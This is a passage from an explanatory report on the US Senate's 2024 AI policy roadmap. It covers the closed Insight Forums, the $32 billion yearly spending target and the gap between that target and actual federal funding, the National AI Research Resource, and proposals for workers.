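# The US Senate's May 2024 AI Roadmap and Its Plan for Public Investment in AI

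## How the roadmap was written and what kind of document it is

On 15 May 2024, four United States senators published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page set of recommendations on how Congress should fund AI research and deal with the technology's risks. The senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, were Democrats Chuck Schumer of New York and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. They called the document a roadmap. Its most prominent recommendation is that the federal government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defense. The roadmap is advice to the Senate and has no legal force, so it created no program and supplied no money.

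As Senate majority leader at the time, Schumer had the largest say over which bills came to a vote, so a plan with his name on it had better prospects than most. But the working group was not a committee and had no power to amend a bill or send one to the full Senate.

### From briefings to forums

Work on the roadmap began with three briefings for senators only, which Schumer, Young and colleagues (2023) announced in a letter to the rest of the Senate on 6 June 2023. The briefings were to cover what AI could already do, where it was heading, and how the military and intelligence agencies used it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a speech in the Congressional Record, Schumer (2023) named Antonio Torralba, a machine-learning professor at MIT, as the speaker for the first session on 13 June. Intelligence and defense officials gave a classified briefing on 11 July, according to *Senate Convenes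 Second and Third AI Briefings*, a summary by the law firm Akin. Federal research officials gave the last briefing on 26 July. José-Marie Griffiths, whom Schumer introduced to colleagues in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing The Third All-Senate Briefing*, moderated it. She had served on the federal National Security Commission on AI, whose spending target the roadmap later adopted.

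On 21 June 2023, between the June and July briefings, Schumer set out his own aims in a speech that his office published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. SAFE stands for security (of the country and of people's jobs), accountability (of companies for how they use AI), foundations (democracy, especially elections) and explainability (a user's ability to learn why a system gave a particular answer). Innovation was to be the "north star". The framework had no bill attached and consisted largely of questions. One was whether the government needed to encourage AI innovation at all or could leave it to private companies. Eleven months later, the working group answered that question by calling for at least $32 billion a year in public investment.

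The second half of the same speech was about procedure. In a congressional hearing, witnesses read opening statements, and then each member gets five minutes of questions, often on unrelated matters. Schumer thought this was too slow and scattered for AI. He proposed "AI Insight Forums", where experts would sit around a table and argue while senators listened. Committees would still hold hearings and remain the "key drivers" of whatever Congress did.

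The four senators held nine forums between 13 September and 6 December 2023, all closed to the press and the public. The working group puts attendance at more than 150 experts, and Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests. The roadmap's appendix lists 169 different people because it includes colleagues who accompanied invited guests to the opening session. The first forum was introductory, and the subjects of the other eight became the roadmap's policy headings: innovation; the workforce; "high impact" uses such as health care and lending; elections; privacy and legal liability; transparency and intellectual property; the risks of AI; and national security.

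### What the recommendations could do

A bill normally starts in the standing committee with authority over its subject, known as the committee of jurisdiction. Both the Senate and the House must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. AI falls under the authority of several committees. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, Schumer said the Rules Committee was working on elections, Commerce on innovation, Armed Services on the military, and Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on the federal workforce. The working group said it existed partly because no single committee could take on all of AI.

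Federal spending takes two kinds of law. An authorization creates a program or permits spending on it, and an appropriation supplies the money. Congress normally passes appropriations every year, but a program can be authorized years before it is funded. For example, parts of the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research, were not yet fully funded, and the senators asked Congress to fund them. Congress can also designate an appropriation as an emergency need so that it does not count against agreed spending limits. The working group wanted to reach its $32 billion through the ordinary yearly process and to use emergency money to fill the gap until then.

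The wording shows that the senators were trying to settle few questions themselves. On who is responsible for harm done by an AI product, the working group only asks committees "to consider whether there is a need" for new or clearer standards. A committee could follow this advice and decide that no such standards are needed. The group also asks committees to "explore" an information-sharing center for AI risks and to "consider" a ban on social scoring, the rating of citizens by their behavior. Some of the language is firmer. For example, the group "supports" a comprehensive federal data privacy law and lists what it should address, but does not pick a bill.

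It does name six pending bills:

- the CREATE AI Act (S. 2714), to authorize the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers
- the AI Grand Challenges Act (S. 4236) and the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), as models for prize competitions
- the Small Business Technological Advancement Act (S. 2330), to let small firms spend certain government-backed loans on software and cloud services
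- the Workforce Data for Analyzing and Tracking Automation Act (S. 2138), to measure automation's effect on jobs
- one section of S. 3050, on gaps in financial regulation, from a bill the four senators had introduced themselves

The senators speak of "passing" only one of the bills, the CREATE AI Act. Their support for the others is looser, and they are only "encouraged by" the one on workforce data. All six pending bills appear under the first three headings, and the other five headings, from elections to national security, contain none. On the day the roadmap came out, the Rules Committee was amending and voting on three bills on AI in elections, and Schumer told the Senate that he strongly supported all three. The roadmap's page on elections mentions none of them.

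### The argument over the closed doors

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an organization that assesses countries' AI policies, objected to the process almost from its start. In June 2023, they and the youth group Encode Justice wrote to Schumer about the senators-only briefings. They welcomed his commitment to bipartisan legislation but told him that "the work of the Congress should be conducted in the open", and that if senators had learned of risks from AI systems, the public should be able to read about them. They asked him to release the briefing materials, open future meetings, and consider the people who are harmed by badly designed systems and seldom consulted by policymakers. In a passage quoted by VentureBeat, they wrote that the Senate had all the more reason to inform the public because AI had become a priority for it.

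Schumer then held nine more closed meetings. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) renewed the criticism in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* on 30 November 2026, when Democrats were about to regain the Senate majority and were debating who should lead them. They call closing the meetings a "consequential mistake" that gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators and left no comprehensive public record. Rotenberg had testified before the 9/11 Commission, and they argue that if it could hold public hearings on terrorism, the Senate could hold them on AI. They also think secrecy contributed to the failure of the AI bills of those years, because without public hearings neither the press nor voters understood what was at stake.

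That last claim is the weakest, because there were public hearings. Miller's (2023) *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, for the news site Tech Policy Press, lists AI hearings by two Senate committees and a Judiciary subcommittee in the week of the first forum alone. The complaint about access and records is harder to dismiss, and it also came from within the Senate. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, called closed sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent". John Thune, then the second-ranking Republican, had a different objection to the format. He complained in an NBC News report, *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*, that senators could not ask questions, and he hoped the Senate would return to its regular procedure.

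The senators' main defense was that they wanted an "unvarnished" discussion among people who rarely met, and there is some reason to think they got one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who later took part in the forum on innovation, told VentureBeat that people can be more direct away from their public talking points, though nobody is then accountable for what they say. Schumer opened the forum on AI risks by asking all seventeen guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they put on a catastrophe from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that a number of people answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter. This is one guest's account, and a critical one, but voters would want to know about such a pattern. The working group reported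 only that participants "varied substantially in their level of concern" in its published summary.

It is less clear that the candor depended on the closed doors. Russell described his objections to a reporter afterwards, and so did union leaders, civil rights lawyers and a former Pentagon official who attended other sessions, so presumably they would have said much the same in public. Company executives might not have, but without a transcript outsiders can't tell what the executives said in private but would have held back at a hearing.

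In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer called the guests "a very balanced group". Of the 22 invited, twelve were current or former chief executives or founders of technology companies, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. Three led unions and two led civil rights organizations. Later forums were generally more balanced. Five of the fifteen guests at the workforce forum came from unions, and after six forums Miller counted 108 guests, of whom 44 came from industry, nearly forty from civil society (including unions) and fourteen from academia. The national security forum was less balanced, with two civil liberties advocates and one union president among its 21 guests, and many from defense and technology firms.

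The claim of balance is fair for the series as a whole, but not for the opening session, which about two thirds of the Senate attended, or for the one on military AI. Three guests attended both: Alex Karp of the defense software company Palantir, Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024), which collected responses the day after the roadmap was published, quotes Venkatasubramanian calling the whole process "skewed and overbalanced". He added that it could still have brought together a real variety of views.

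The roadmap's appendix lists every participant, links to about 140 written statements and summarizes each forum in a paragraph. The statements cover nearly everyone who spoke at the last eight sessions, so Hickok and Rotenberg overstate their case when they say that nobody outside the forums could assess the claims being made. But the appendix links to no statements from the opening session, which had the most famous guests and the largest audience of senators.

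The summaries don't make up for the lack of a transcript either. They almost never attribute a view to anyone, and they tend to emphasize agreement. In the summary of the national security forum, participants agree on the need for "robust investments" in AI. Matthew Biggs, president of a federation of professional and technical workers' unions, told Miller that technology companies had asked the government to make big bets on AI. He said he had replied that this meant billions of taxpayers' dollars and had called for strict oversight of the spending. The American Civil Liberties Union's written statement for the same session warned against exempting security agencies from AI safeguards. The summary omits both points. Readers can find the ACLU's warning through the links, but Biggs's exchange with the companies is known only because he described it to a reporter.

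Hickok and Rotenberg are therefore right about the public record. The senators put the guests in one room to hear them disagree, but published very little of those disagreements and mostly released what guests had prepared. Releasing transcripts some months later would have met most of the objection, though the guests would have been somewhat less frank.

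## The call for $32 billion a year

The working group took its spending target from the National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired. In *Accelerating AI Innovation*, part of its 2021 final report, the commission put federal spending on non-defense AI research and development at about $1 billion in fiscal 2020. It asked Congress to double that every year, to $32 billion in fiscal 2026. (A federal fiscal year begins the previous October, so fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 through September 2026.)

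The commission's *Funding Recommendation Table* reaches $32 billion by doubling $1 billion five times. It sets $2 billion for fiscal 2022, then $4 billion, $8 billion, $16 billion and $32 billion for fiscal 2026. It skips fiscal 2021, for which the Trump administration had already requested $1.5 billion. Doubling every year, six times between 2020 and 2026, would have given $64 billion.

The commission wanted much more money because professors and graduate students were leaving universities for industry, and because it thought companies would neglect some important research, such as ways of testing AI systems and protecting privacy. It reached $32 billion by doubling funding five times, not by adding up the cost of particular projects, and it called all the amounts in its table "initial estimates". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026)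 puts all federal research and development in fiscal 2025, including military research, at about $192 billion. Spending $32 billion on non-defense AI would have equaled about a sixth of that.

Schumer had wanted spending on this scale for years. At a conference the commission organized in November 2019, he presented a draft plan for $100 billion over five years, according to Axios' *A $100 billion proposal to boost U.S. AI funding* (2019).

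### Why the senators wanted emergency money

By the time of the roadmap, spending was well behind the commission's schedule. It had reached about $3 billion in fiscal 2023, according to *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024). About $1.8 billion of that went to "core" AI work, and the rest was the AI portion of research in other fields, such as robotics. Congress had already settled fiscal 2024 at roughly the same level, so spending would have had to more than triple in each of the next two budgets to reach $32 billion by fiscal 2026. The senators kept the commission's target but dropped its deadline, asking Congress to reach it "as soon as possible".

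Emergency appropriations were attractive because they were exempt from the spending caps for fiscal 2024 and 2025. Under those caps, another $29 billion for AI in the regular budget would have had to come from other programs. "We do believe it's emergency funding," Schumer said at the press conference, adding that the senators would work out the best way to get it done.

Schumer's model was the CHIPS and Science Act, which he had helped design and which made a similar investment in semiconductors. The law's research programs were underfunded, which shows why he was wary of the regular budget. The Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan Group of Senators Release Legislative Roadmap Report on Artificial Intelligence Policy* noted that most federal research agencies, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) in particular, had received significant budget cuts.

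Still, emergency money is an odd way to meet an annual target. In *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote, "Permanent emergency. Sigh." The senators presented the money as a stopgap until the regular budget reached the target, but they gave no schedule for reaching it.

Mowshowitz also thought the senators had turned the commission's gradual steps into $32 billion at once. That is a little unfair, since Schumer had said in 2023 that the money "doesn't have to happen all at once", but the worry about speed is reasonable. The commission wanted funding for several of its chip research programs to rise only as "absorptive capacity increases", meaning as fast as agencies and researchers could use the money well. The senators did not explain how agencies that spent $3 billion on AI research would use ten times as much.

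### What the money was for

The commission's $32 billion was for research and development. The senators wrote "AI innovation" instead, and their list of priorities for the emergency money is much broader. Research comes first: an effort across the main science agencies, data that AI systems can readily use, prize competitions, robotics, and a laboratory for finding new materials with AI. The list also includes:

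- grants to help local election offices prepare for AI and improve their cybersecurity
- staff and computer systems for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls
- overdue maintenance on the buildings of the National Institute of Standards and Technology
- new technology for government services, and tools to find inefficiencies in federal laws and rules

Some of these are probably good uses of public money, but repairing buildings is not AI research. The roadmap doesn't give an amount for any of the items. Mowshowitz complained that Schumer had taken the commission's number and attached a "laundry list" to it without making a budget, which seems to me an accurate description of the document.

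 Nobody can say how close the country is to the target, because the senators never defined which existing programs count toward it.

Some news reports also got the period wrong. The Associated Press story *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI* (Jalonick, 2024) gave the figure as $32 billion "over the next three years", and GZERO Media's *Chuck Schumer's light touch plan for AI* also gave three years. The roadmap calls for "at least $32 billion per year", or at least $96 billion over three years once spending reaches that level. Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map* reported the period correctly. Schumer's own wording was ambiguous, since he told the Senate about "a $32 billion surge in emergency funding" without giving a period.

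Defense spending would have been on top of the $32 billion. The senators listed military priorities separately, including more AI work at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, reliable software for autonomous weapons platforms, and defenses against AI-assisted biological and chemical threats. They gave no figure for these either. Ambrose quotes Schumer telling reporters that the defense spending would be "probably about as large as the non-defense", which implies a total of about $64 billion a year. The commission had recommended $8 billion a year for military AI research, a quarter of the amount Schumer suggested for defense.

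### The case for spending

The senators justified the spending mainly by pointing to competition with China. In his *Floor Remarks On The Success Of The Second Bipartisan AI Insight Forum*, Schumer warned that if China took the lead in AI, it would become the world's largest economy and set authoritarian values for the technology. He also said nearly everyone at that forum considered $32 billion "a floor, not a ceiling", though the session was closed and this is his own account. Rounds estimated that China was spending about ten times as much as the United States on developing AI, according to Insurance Journal's *US Senators Unveil AI Policy Roadmap, Seek Government Funding Boost*.

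If Rounds meant non-defense public money, ten times the American figure would be about $30 billion, close to the $32 billion target. But the report of his remarks gives no source for the ratio, and Axios had noted in 2019 that totals for Chinese government spending are hard to find. Heinrich told the Associated Press that the United States had the lead "at this moment". If both senators were right, the country was leading without having matched China's public spending, so the ratio alone would not justify spending $32 billion a year.

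The better argument for public money is that it would fund research that companies do not pay for. Rounds said the spending would "pay dividends" to taxpayers in the long term, for example through cancer treatments. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a company that funds early research captures only part of the benefit, because others can build on the results. Companies therefore do less of it than would be best for society. Federal agencies paid for much of the early work on neural networks and language processing, decades before there were products to sell. On this view, public research gives companies more to invest in and does not displace their spending.

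This is a sound argument for public research, but it does not establish the amount, since it would support $10 billion a year of public money about as well as $32 billion. CSIS puts private investment in American AI at more than $109 billion in 2024.

### The objections

Fiscal conservatives objected to industrial policy, meaning government attempts to steer investment toward chosen industries. In *The Good, The Bad, and the Unanswered in Sen. Schumer's AI Roadmap*, published by a taxpayers' group, Londoño (2024) argued that such policies had failed repeatedly and that most items on the list would waste money. He wanted Congress to instead restore full expensing of private research, which lets a company deduct the whole cost from taxable income in the year it spends the money.

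A tax deduction is simpler than a grant program, and it leaves the choice of projects to people who are risking their own money. But it mostly helps research a company already expects to profit from, and it does little for universities, which generally pay no tax on their research. So it doesn't solve the problem CSIS describes. Londoño did accept spending on better government data, modern software, and the search for inefficient rules, on the grounds that it would save money later. These items are among the furthest from the research the commission wanted to fund.

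Critics of the large technology companies worried instead that the money would end up with the industry. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned in a statement on the roadmap that the investment "risks further consolidating power back in AI infrastructure providers". Researchers with federal AI grants may well spend much of the money renting computers from these companies, which own the data centers and sell computing power. Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, objected in *Senator Schumer's New AI Roadmap Falls Short* that there were no guarantees against this. Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told Roll Call that the plan would pour tax dollars into "private sector profiteering".

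Most of these critics accepted public spending in principle but wanted conditions on it. Lynn thought that "smart public investment" could create alternatives to the dominant companies. Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*, a "shadow report" to the roadmap, called for an industrial policy that would serve the public interest and prevent further concentration in the industry.

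The senators could reply that their list names public agencies and national laboratories, not companies, and that they also wanted to help startups compete. CSIS's argument answers Londoño well but Lynn poorly. If private firms turn public research into products, and only a few firms have the computers and data to do so, then public research may strengthen those few. Rules on who could receive the money, or on access to the results, would have partly answered the objection, but the senators attached none to the $32 billion and left such details to the committees.

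### What the government actually spent

The surge in funding did not happen. After Republicans won the Senate in November 2024, the policy analyst Andrew Lokay predicted in Roll Call's *Schumer's AI road map might take GOP detour* (2024) that $32 billion would be "a tough sell" if the new majority wanted to cut spending. His prediction is supported by official figures, which the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD) collects from the agencies each year. NITRD (2026), published in May, covers fiscal 2024 to 2026, and an earlier NITRD report covers 2023.

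| Fiscal year | Commission's target | Official count | Official count without defense offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.9 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $4.2 billion (estimate) | $3.3 billion (estimate) |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.8 billion (request) | $2.2 billion (request) |

The last column, which subtracts defense spending from NITRD's totals, is the one to compare with the target. NITRD's web page on AI research calls these totals "nondefense", but they match tables that include DARPA and the armed services. Non-defense spending in 2023 was therefore closer to $2.5 billion than to the $3 billion that Ambrose and others gave. By fiscal 2025, spending was about a fifth of the commission's target for that year. Emergency money contributed almost nothing. The 2025 count includes about $105 million in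 supplemental funds for core AI research, but $100 million of that went to the military.

Even the modest growth in the table comes partly from a change in accounting. In the earlier report, the National Institutes of Health counted about 30 percent of its fiscal 2024 spending on large-scale data as AI research. In the 2026 report it counted about 40 percent for the same year, which added more than $100 million.

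The commission may also have been measuring something different. It described its $1 billion baseline as non-defense AI research but did not say whether that included the AI portion of research in other fields. If it meant core AI research only, the comparable figure for fiscal 2025 is $1.6 billion, not $3.3 billion. Neither figure would include the election grants or building repairs on the senators' list. Under either definition, spending was still less than a quarter of the $16 billion target for 2025.

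For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration requested less. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that the administration wanted to cut NSF by $4.9 billion, to $3.9 billion, while keeping the agency's AI and quantum funding at current levels. But NITRD's figures show funding for NSF's core AI research falling by a quarter, from $549 million to $412 million, and the AI portion of its other research falling by more than two thirds, from $341 million to $105 million. Much AI research happens inside other fields, so it is hard to protect AI while cutting those fields.

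The overall drop from $4.2 billion to $2.8 billion is somewhat misleading, because requests tend to be lower than what agencies later report. The Biden administration requested $3.3 billion for fiscal 2025, and the count for that year is now $4.2 billion. The $2.8 billion request is about 15 percent below that earlier request. Congress also sets the final amounts, and the May 2026 report does not include what it enacted for fiscal 2026. But even if Congress had kept non-defense AI research at its 2025 level, non-defense spending would have been about a tenth of $32 billion.

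The administration's next budget proposal, in April 2026, favored computing hardware. It included $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers, as Buntz (2026) reported in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*, and would cut non-defense research and development by 10 percent overall. The four senators had wanted to fund AI in addition to the rest of the science budget, which this proposal would shrink.

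## Computing power for researchers and help for workers

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers, was the furthest along of the items on the senators' spending list. NSF had launched a pilot in January 2024, four months before the roadmap, and the senators wanted Congress to make the resource permanent.

### How the pool works

Through the NAIRR, NSF connects researchers with machines and services that other organizations own. Ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations joined at the launch, according to NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*. Six national supercomputers supplied computing time, including two in Austin described in the Texas Advanced Computing Center's *NSF Selects TACC Supercomputers for National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024). Kelley (2026) reported in *The National Science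 Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* that the private partners include NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft.

Researchers can get open datasets and open models directly from the pilot's website. They have to apply for computing time or for access to certain models over the internet, as a brochure titled NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* explains.

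The permanent version would work much the same way. The most recent bill, the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), would open it to researchers, teachers and students in the United States who belong to a university, a nonprofit, a government body or a federally funded research center. Small businesses would qualify only if they had received federal funding, and people working for certain foreign governments could not apply. A new office at NSF would draw up the budget, handle applications and accept contributions from agencies, states and private organizations. It could charge fees but would have to keep a free tier.

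The main difference is that the bill would require NSF by law to set up the NAIRR within a year. NSF started the pilot under an executive order from President Biden, so a later administration could end it without asking Congress. But the bill doesn't specify any funding, and it ties the size of the free tier to "available funds". If Congress passed the bill and appropriated nothing, the NAIRR would be permanent but would have very little to offer researchers.

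### The bill stalled and the program continued

The senators called for passing the CREATE AI Act, funding the NAIRR as part of a government-wide research effort, and expanding it enough for all 50 states to take part. Heinrich, Rounds and Young were sponsors of the bill. It cleared committee, and its backers hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill in December 2024. In its *Startup News Digest 12/06/24* (2024), the startup advocacy group Engine reported that Congress would probably leave the AI bill out, and warned that the NAIRR pilot was at risk because Donald Trump planned to target Biden's order. The bill expired with that Congress, along with most other AI legislation.

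Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced the bill in the House in March 2025. Their version invites companies to help pay for the NAIRR, according to Nextgov/FCW's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025). Three of the four senators who wrote the roadmap, joined by Democrat Cory Booker, introduced a new Senate version on 29 April 2026. By then supporters could present the program as Trump's policy too. Rounds said the bill would help the NAIRR meet the goals of the president's AI Action Plan, according to *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), from Senator Young's office.

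The House Science Committee approved the House version of the bill 29–0 on 25 June 2026, the last action listed in LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). AIP's *CREATE AI Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the Senate version after its introduction.

Obernolte has also included the NAIRR in a much larger draft bill with Democrat Lori Trahan. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would block state AI laws for three years. A large package may be the NAIRR's best chance of getting a vote, but it also ties a program that nobody on the committee opposed to one of the most disputed questions in AI policy.

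NSF went ahead without the law. In September 2026 it awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a permanent operations center (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The center will build a single national website, train users, coordinate the suppliers and move suitable parts of the pilot into a long-term program. At $7 million a year, the award covers running the pool, but the partners still have to supply the computing.

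According to Bruch, the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in two and a half years. This literally meets the senators' aim for the states, but the average is 18 per state, and a state counts as reached even if it has only one team. A separate NSF program may do more. In August 2026, NSF announced $100 million for regional hubs, in which state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies will work together to expand access to computing.

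(The name may be changing. Hoke (2026), in *Building the Future of AI Accessibility*, expands the same acronym as "National Architecture for Innovation, Research, and Resource-sharing".)

### Whether it frees researchers from the large companies

Supporters mostly argue that AI research should not depend on a few firms. Obernolte worried that advanced work "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Companies produced more than 90 percent of the notable models that Stanford's AI Index tracked for 2025, according to Klosowski's *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (2026). Klosowski argues that universities and hospitals know which problems matter in a lab or on a ward, and can test whether a model works outside the place where it was developed.

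Some supporters care more about safety. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said the bill would support independent testing of AI models and research on preventing loss of control over them.

But some of the same companies supply the pool. Kak and Myers West had warned about public AI money flowing back to the owners of AI infrastructure, and the CREATE AI Act has no rule against it. NSF could acquire computing for the NAIRR or accept it as a gift. If it buys from the large cloud companies, public money goes to them. Gifts cost taxpayers little, but researchers depend on what the companies choose to give. Two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council, support the bill, so the industry evidently doesn't see it as a threat.

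Who owns the chips matters little to a biologist who needs a week of computing time, but it matters more to someone testing a company's model for dangerous flaws, because a company that donates access can also withdraw it. The national supercomputers are an alternative for some of this work, though researchers who use them still can't access a model that its owner keeps private.

Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, supported the NAIRR in the responses that Miller and Hendrix collected, but thought it could not by itself stop early leaders from becoming monopolies. He wanted rules against anticompetitive practices and a study of further public investment, including publicly run AI systems.

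Klosowski points out that a university that lends its computers to the pool pays for electricity and staff, and will have little reason to continue if it gets nothing back. He suggests that agreements promise each contributor something specific, such as computing time or a share of the research funding.

### Chips, laboratories and prizes

The other computing proposals were about building better AI and were less detailed. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wanted money "as needed" for the Commerce, Energy and Defense departments and NSF to research future high-end AI chips. The research would include co-design, in which engineers develop chips and software together so that each suits the other. The senators also wanted new manufacturing techniques that US factories could use.

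The underfunded CHIPS and Science Act accounts on the senators' list included the Energy Department's microelectronics programs and its Advanced Scientific Computing Research program, which supports computing at the national laboratories. The list also included NSF's technology directorate, NSF education programs that include training for technicians, and the Commerce Department's regional technology hubs. These accounts were probably the easiest part of the list to act on, since the programs already existed in law and needed only appropriations.

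The "AI Grand Challenges" would be prize competitions. The government states a problem and pays whoever solves it, so it doesn't have to pick the right team in advance. The senators modeled the challenges on S. 4178, S. 4236, and earlier contests run by DARPA, other agencies and the private XPRIZE foundation. They wanted challenges that would "fundamentally transform the process of science, engineering, or medicine", and others that focused on secure and efficient software and hardware.

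In a field as expensive as AI, prizes favor teams that already have money and computers, because contestants usually pay for their own work until they win. University teams would therefore need something like the NAIRR to compete. Both bills expired with the 2023–2024 Congress, but Obernolte and Trahan's 2026 draft, *The Great American AI Act*, has one section on federal grand challenges and another on the NAIRR.

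### What the senators offered workers

Some of the roadmap's workforce proposals were meant to help the country build or use AI. The senators asked committees to consider making immigration easier for highly skilled scientists and engineers, without naming a visa or a number. They also wanted the government to recruit AI specialists through existing programs such as the U.S. Digital Service.

The rest were for people whose jobs AI might change or eliminate:

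- consultation of employers, unions and other groups as companies develop AI and put it to use
- incentives for businesses to retrain employees, and for workers to take courses at community colleges and universities
- a "policy framework" in case more capable general-purpose AI displaces workers on a large scale
- a bill (S. 2138) for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to measure jobs lost and created through automation, with a board to advise on training

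The senators argued that workers of every kind, "from blue collar positions to C-suite executives", were worried, and that the country should prepare them. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, disliked the roadmap's attention to extreme risks but counted the retraining and measurement among its strengths.

Labor's allies wanted enforceable rights, but the roadmap's wording would not require employers to consult anyone before introducing AI. Friends of the Earth and its partners called for "putting workers in a decision-making position on AI", a much stronger demand than consultation. For displaced workers, the roadmap proposes only "exploration" of solutions, including companies' own best practices, and doesn't mention any specific remedy, such as longer unemployment benefits.

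Two years later, the AFL-CIO (the largest federation of American unions) and its allies complained that the Senate had yet to consider comprehensive AI legislation. In their letter, published by the Economic Policy Institute as *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), they welcomed bills to improve labor data but asked for minimum national protections that states could exceed. Their concerns included discrimination, privacy and economic security.

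The best argument for studying the problem first is that nobody yet knows which jobs need help. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili, also of Mercatus, said early evidence did not show broad job losses from AI. Data on young workers in the most exposed fields looked more like slower hiring than layoffs, and some of the slowdown may have started before the main generative AI models came out. Ken Clark, who runs a workforce group in Indianapolis, told the same panel that AI was changing far more jobs than it was replacing, and that the larger risk was losing the entry-level jobs where people learn a trade. *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, quotes both.

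This is a fair reason to delay designing a large retraining program, but not to delay rules on workplace surveillance or biased hiring software, because those harms don't depend on how many jobs AI eventually replaces.

### The search for better data

S. 2138, which Young had sponsored with Democrat Gary Peters, expired with the other bills. The problem it addressed was already old. According to *Chairman Walberg Leads Bill to Modernize Workforce Data for Age of AI* (2026), from Representative Walberg's office, Congress told the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2019 to plan how to collect data on automation and AI, and the resulting report found policymakers lacked the data they needed. Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the bureau, said in *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI’s Impact*, from Senator Kelly's office, that the country was spending billions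 on AI and "virtually nothing" on measuring its effects on workers.

Several successors followed. The table shows how far three of them had got by the end of July 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Add AI questions to federal surveys, create a research hub at the Labor Department, and make employers disclose when AI contributed to a mass layoff | Senate subcommittee hearing, July 2026 |
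| AI DATA Act (S. 4742) | Update three existing labor surveys, ask businesses about AI every quarter for ten years, and require an annual report | Sent to the Senate labor committee, June 2026 |
| AWARE Act (H.R. 9381) | Have the Bureau of Labor Statistics collect data on how employers use AI and how it affects jobs | Approved by a House committee, June 2026 |

In the House, even collecting data on how AI affects jobs has become partisan. The AWARE Act passed its committee 19–14, with only one Democrat in favor, as the CHRO Association's *Newly Introduced Bill Would Expand Data Collection on AI Job Impacts* reported. The Science Committee unanimously approved the NAIRR the same day. The AWARE Act would not regulate AI or create new protections for workers. The two Senate bills have sponsors from both parties, including Young for the AI DATA Act.

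Retraining has moved even more slowly. Three Democrats proposed training grants in December 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025). In June 2026, the House Science Committee approved a bill to expand AI education and workforce training at NSF.

The layoff rule in the PREPARE Act goes further than anything the roadmap proposed for workers, because it would put a legal duty on employers. A separate bill described in the National Law Review would require companies to report AI's effects on jobs to the government, which would publish the results every quarter. Either measure would make job losses from AI easier to see, but neither would give those workers money or training.

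## Leaving the laws to the committees

The four senators left the Senate's committees to draft nearly all the new rules that might be needed. Schumer said the group had always intended to "supplement, not supplant" the committees' work, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024).

### Why the senators did not write one AI law

No single Senate committee covers AI, and each one already knows the laws and agencies in its own field. Partly for this reason, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group asked each committee to look for gaps in the laws it oversees.

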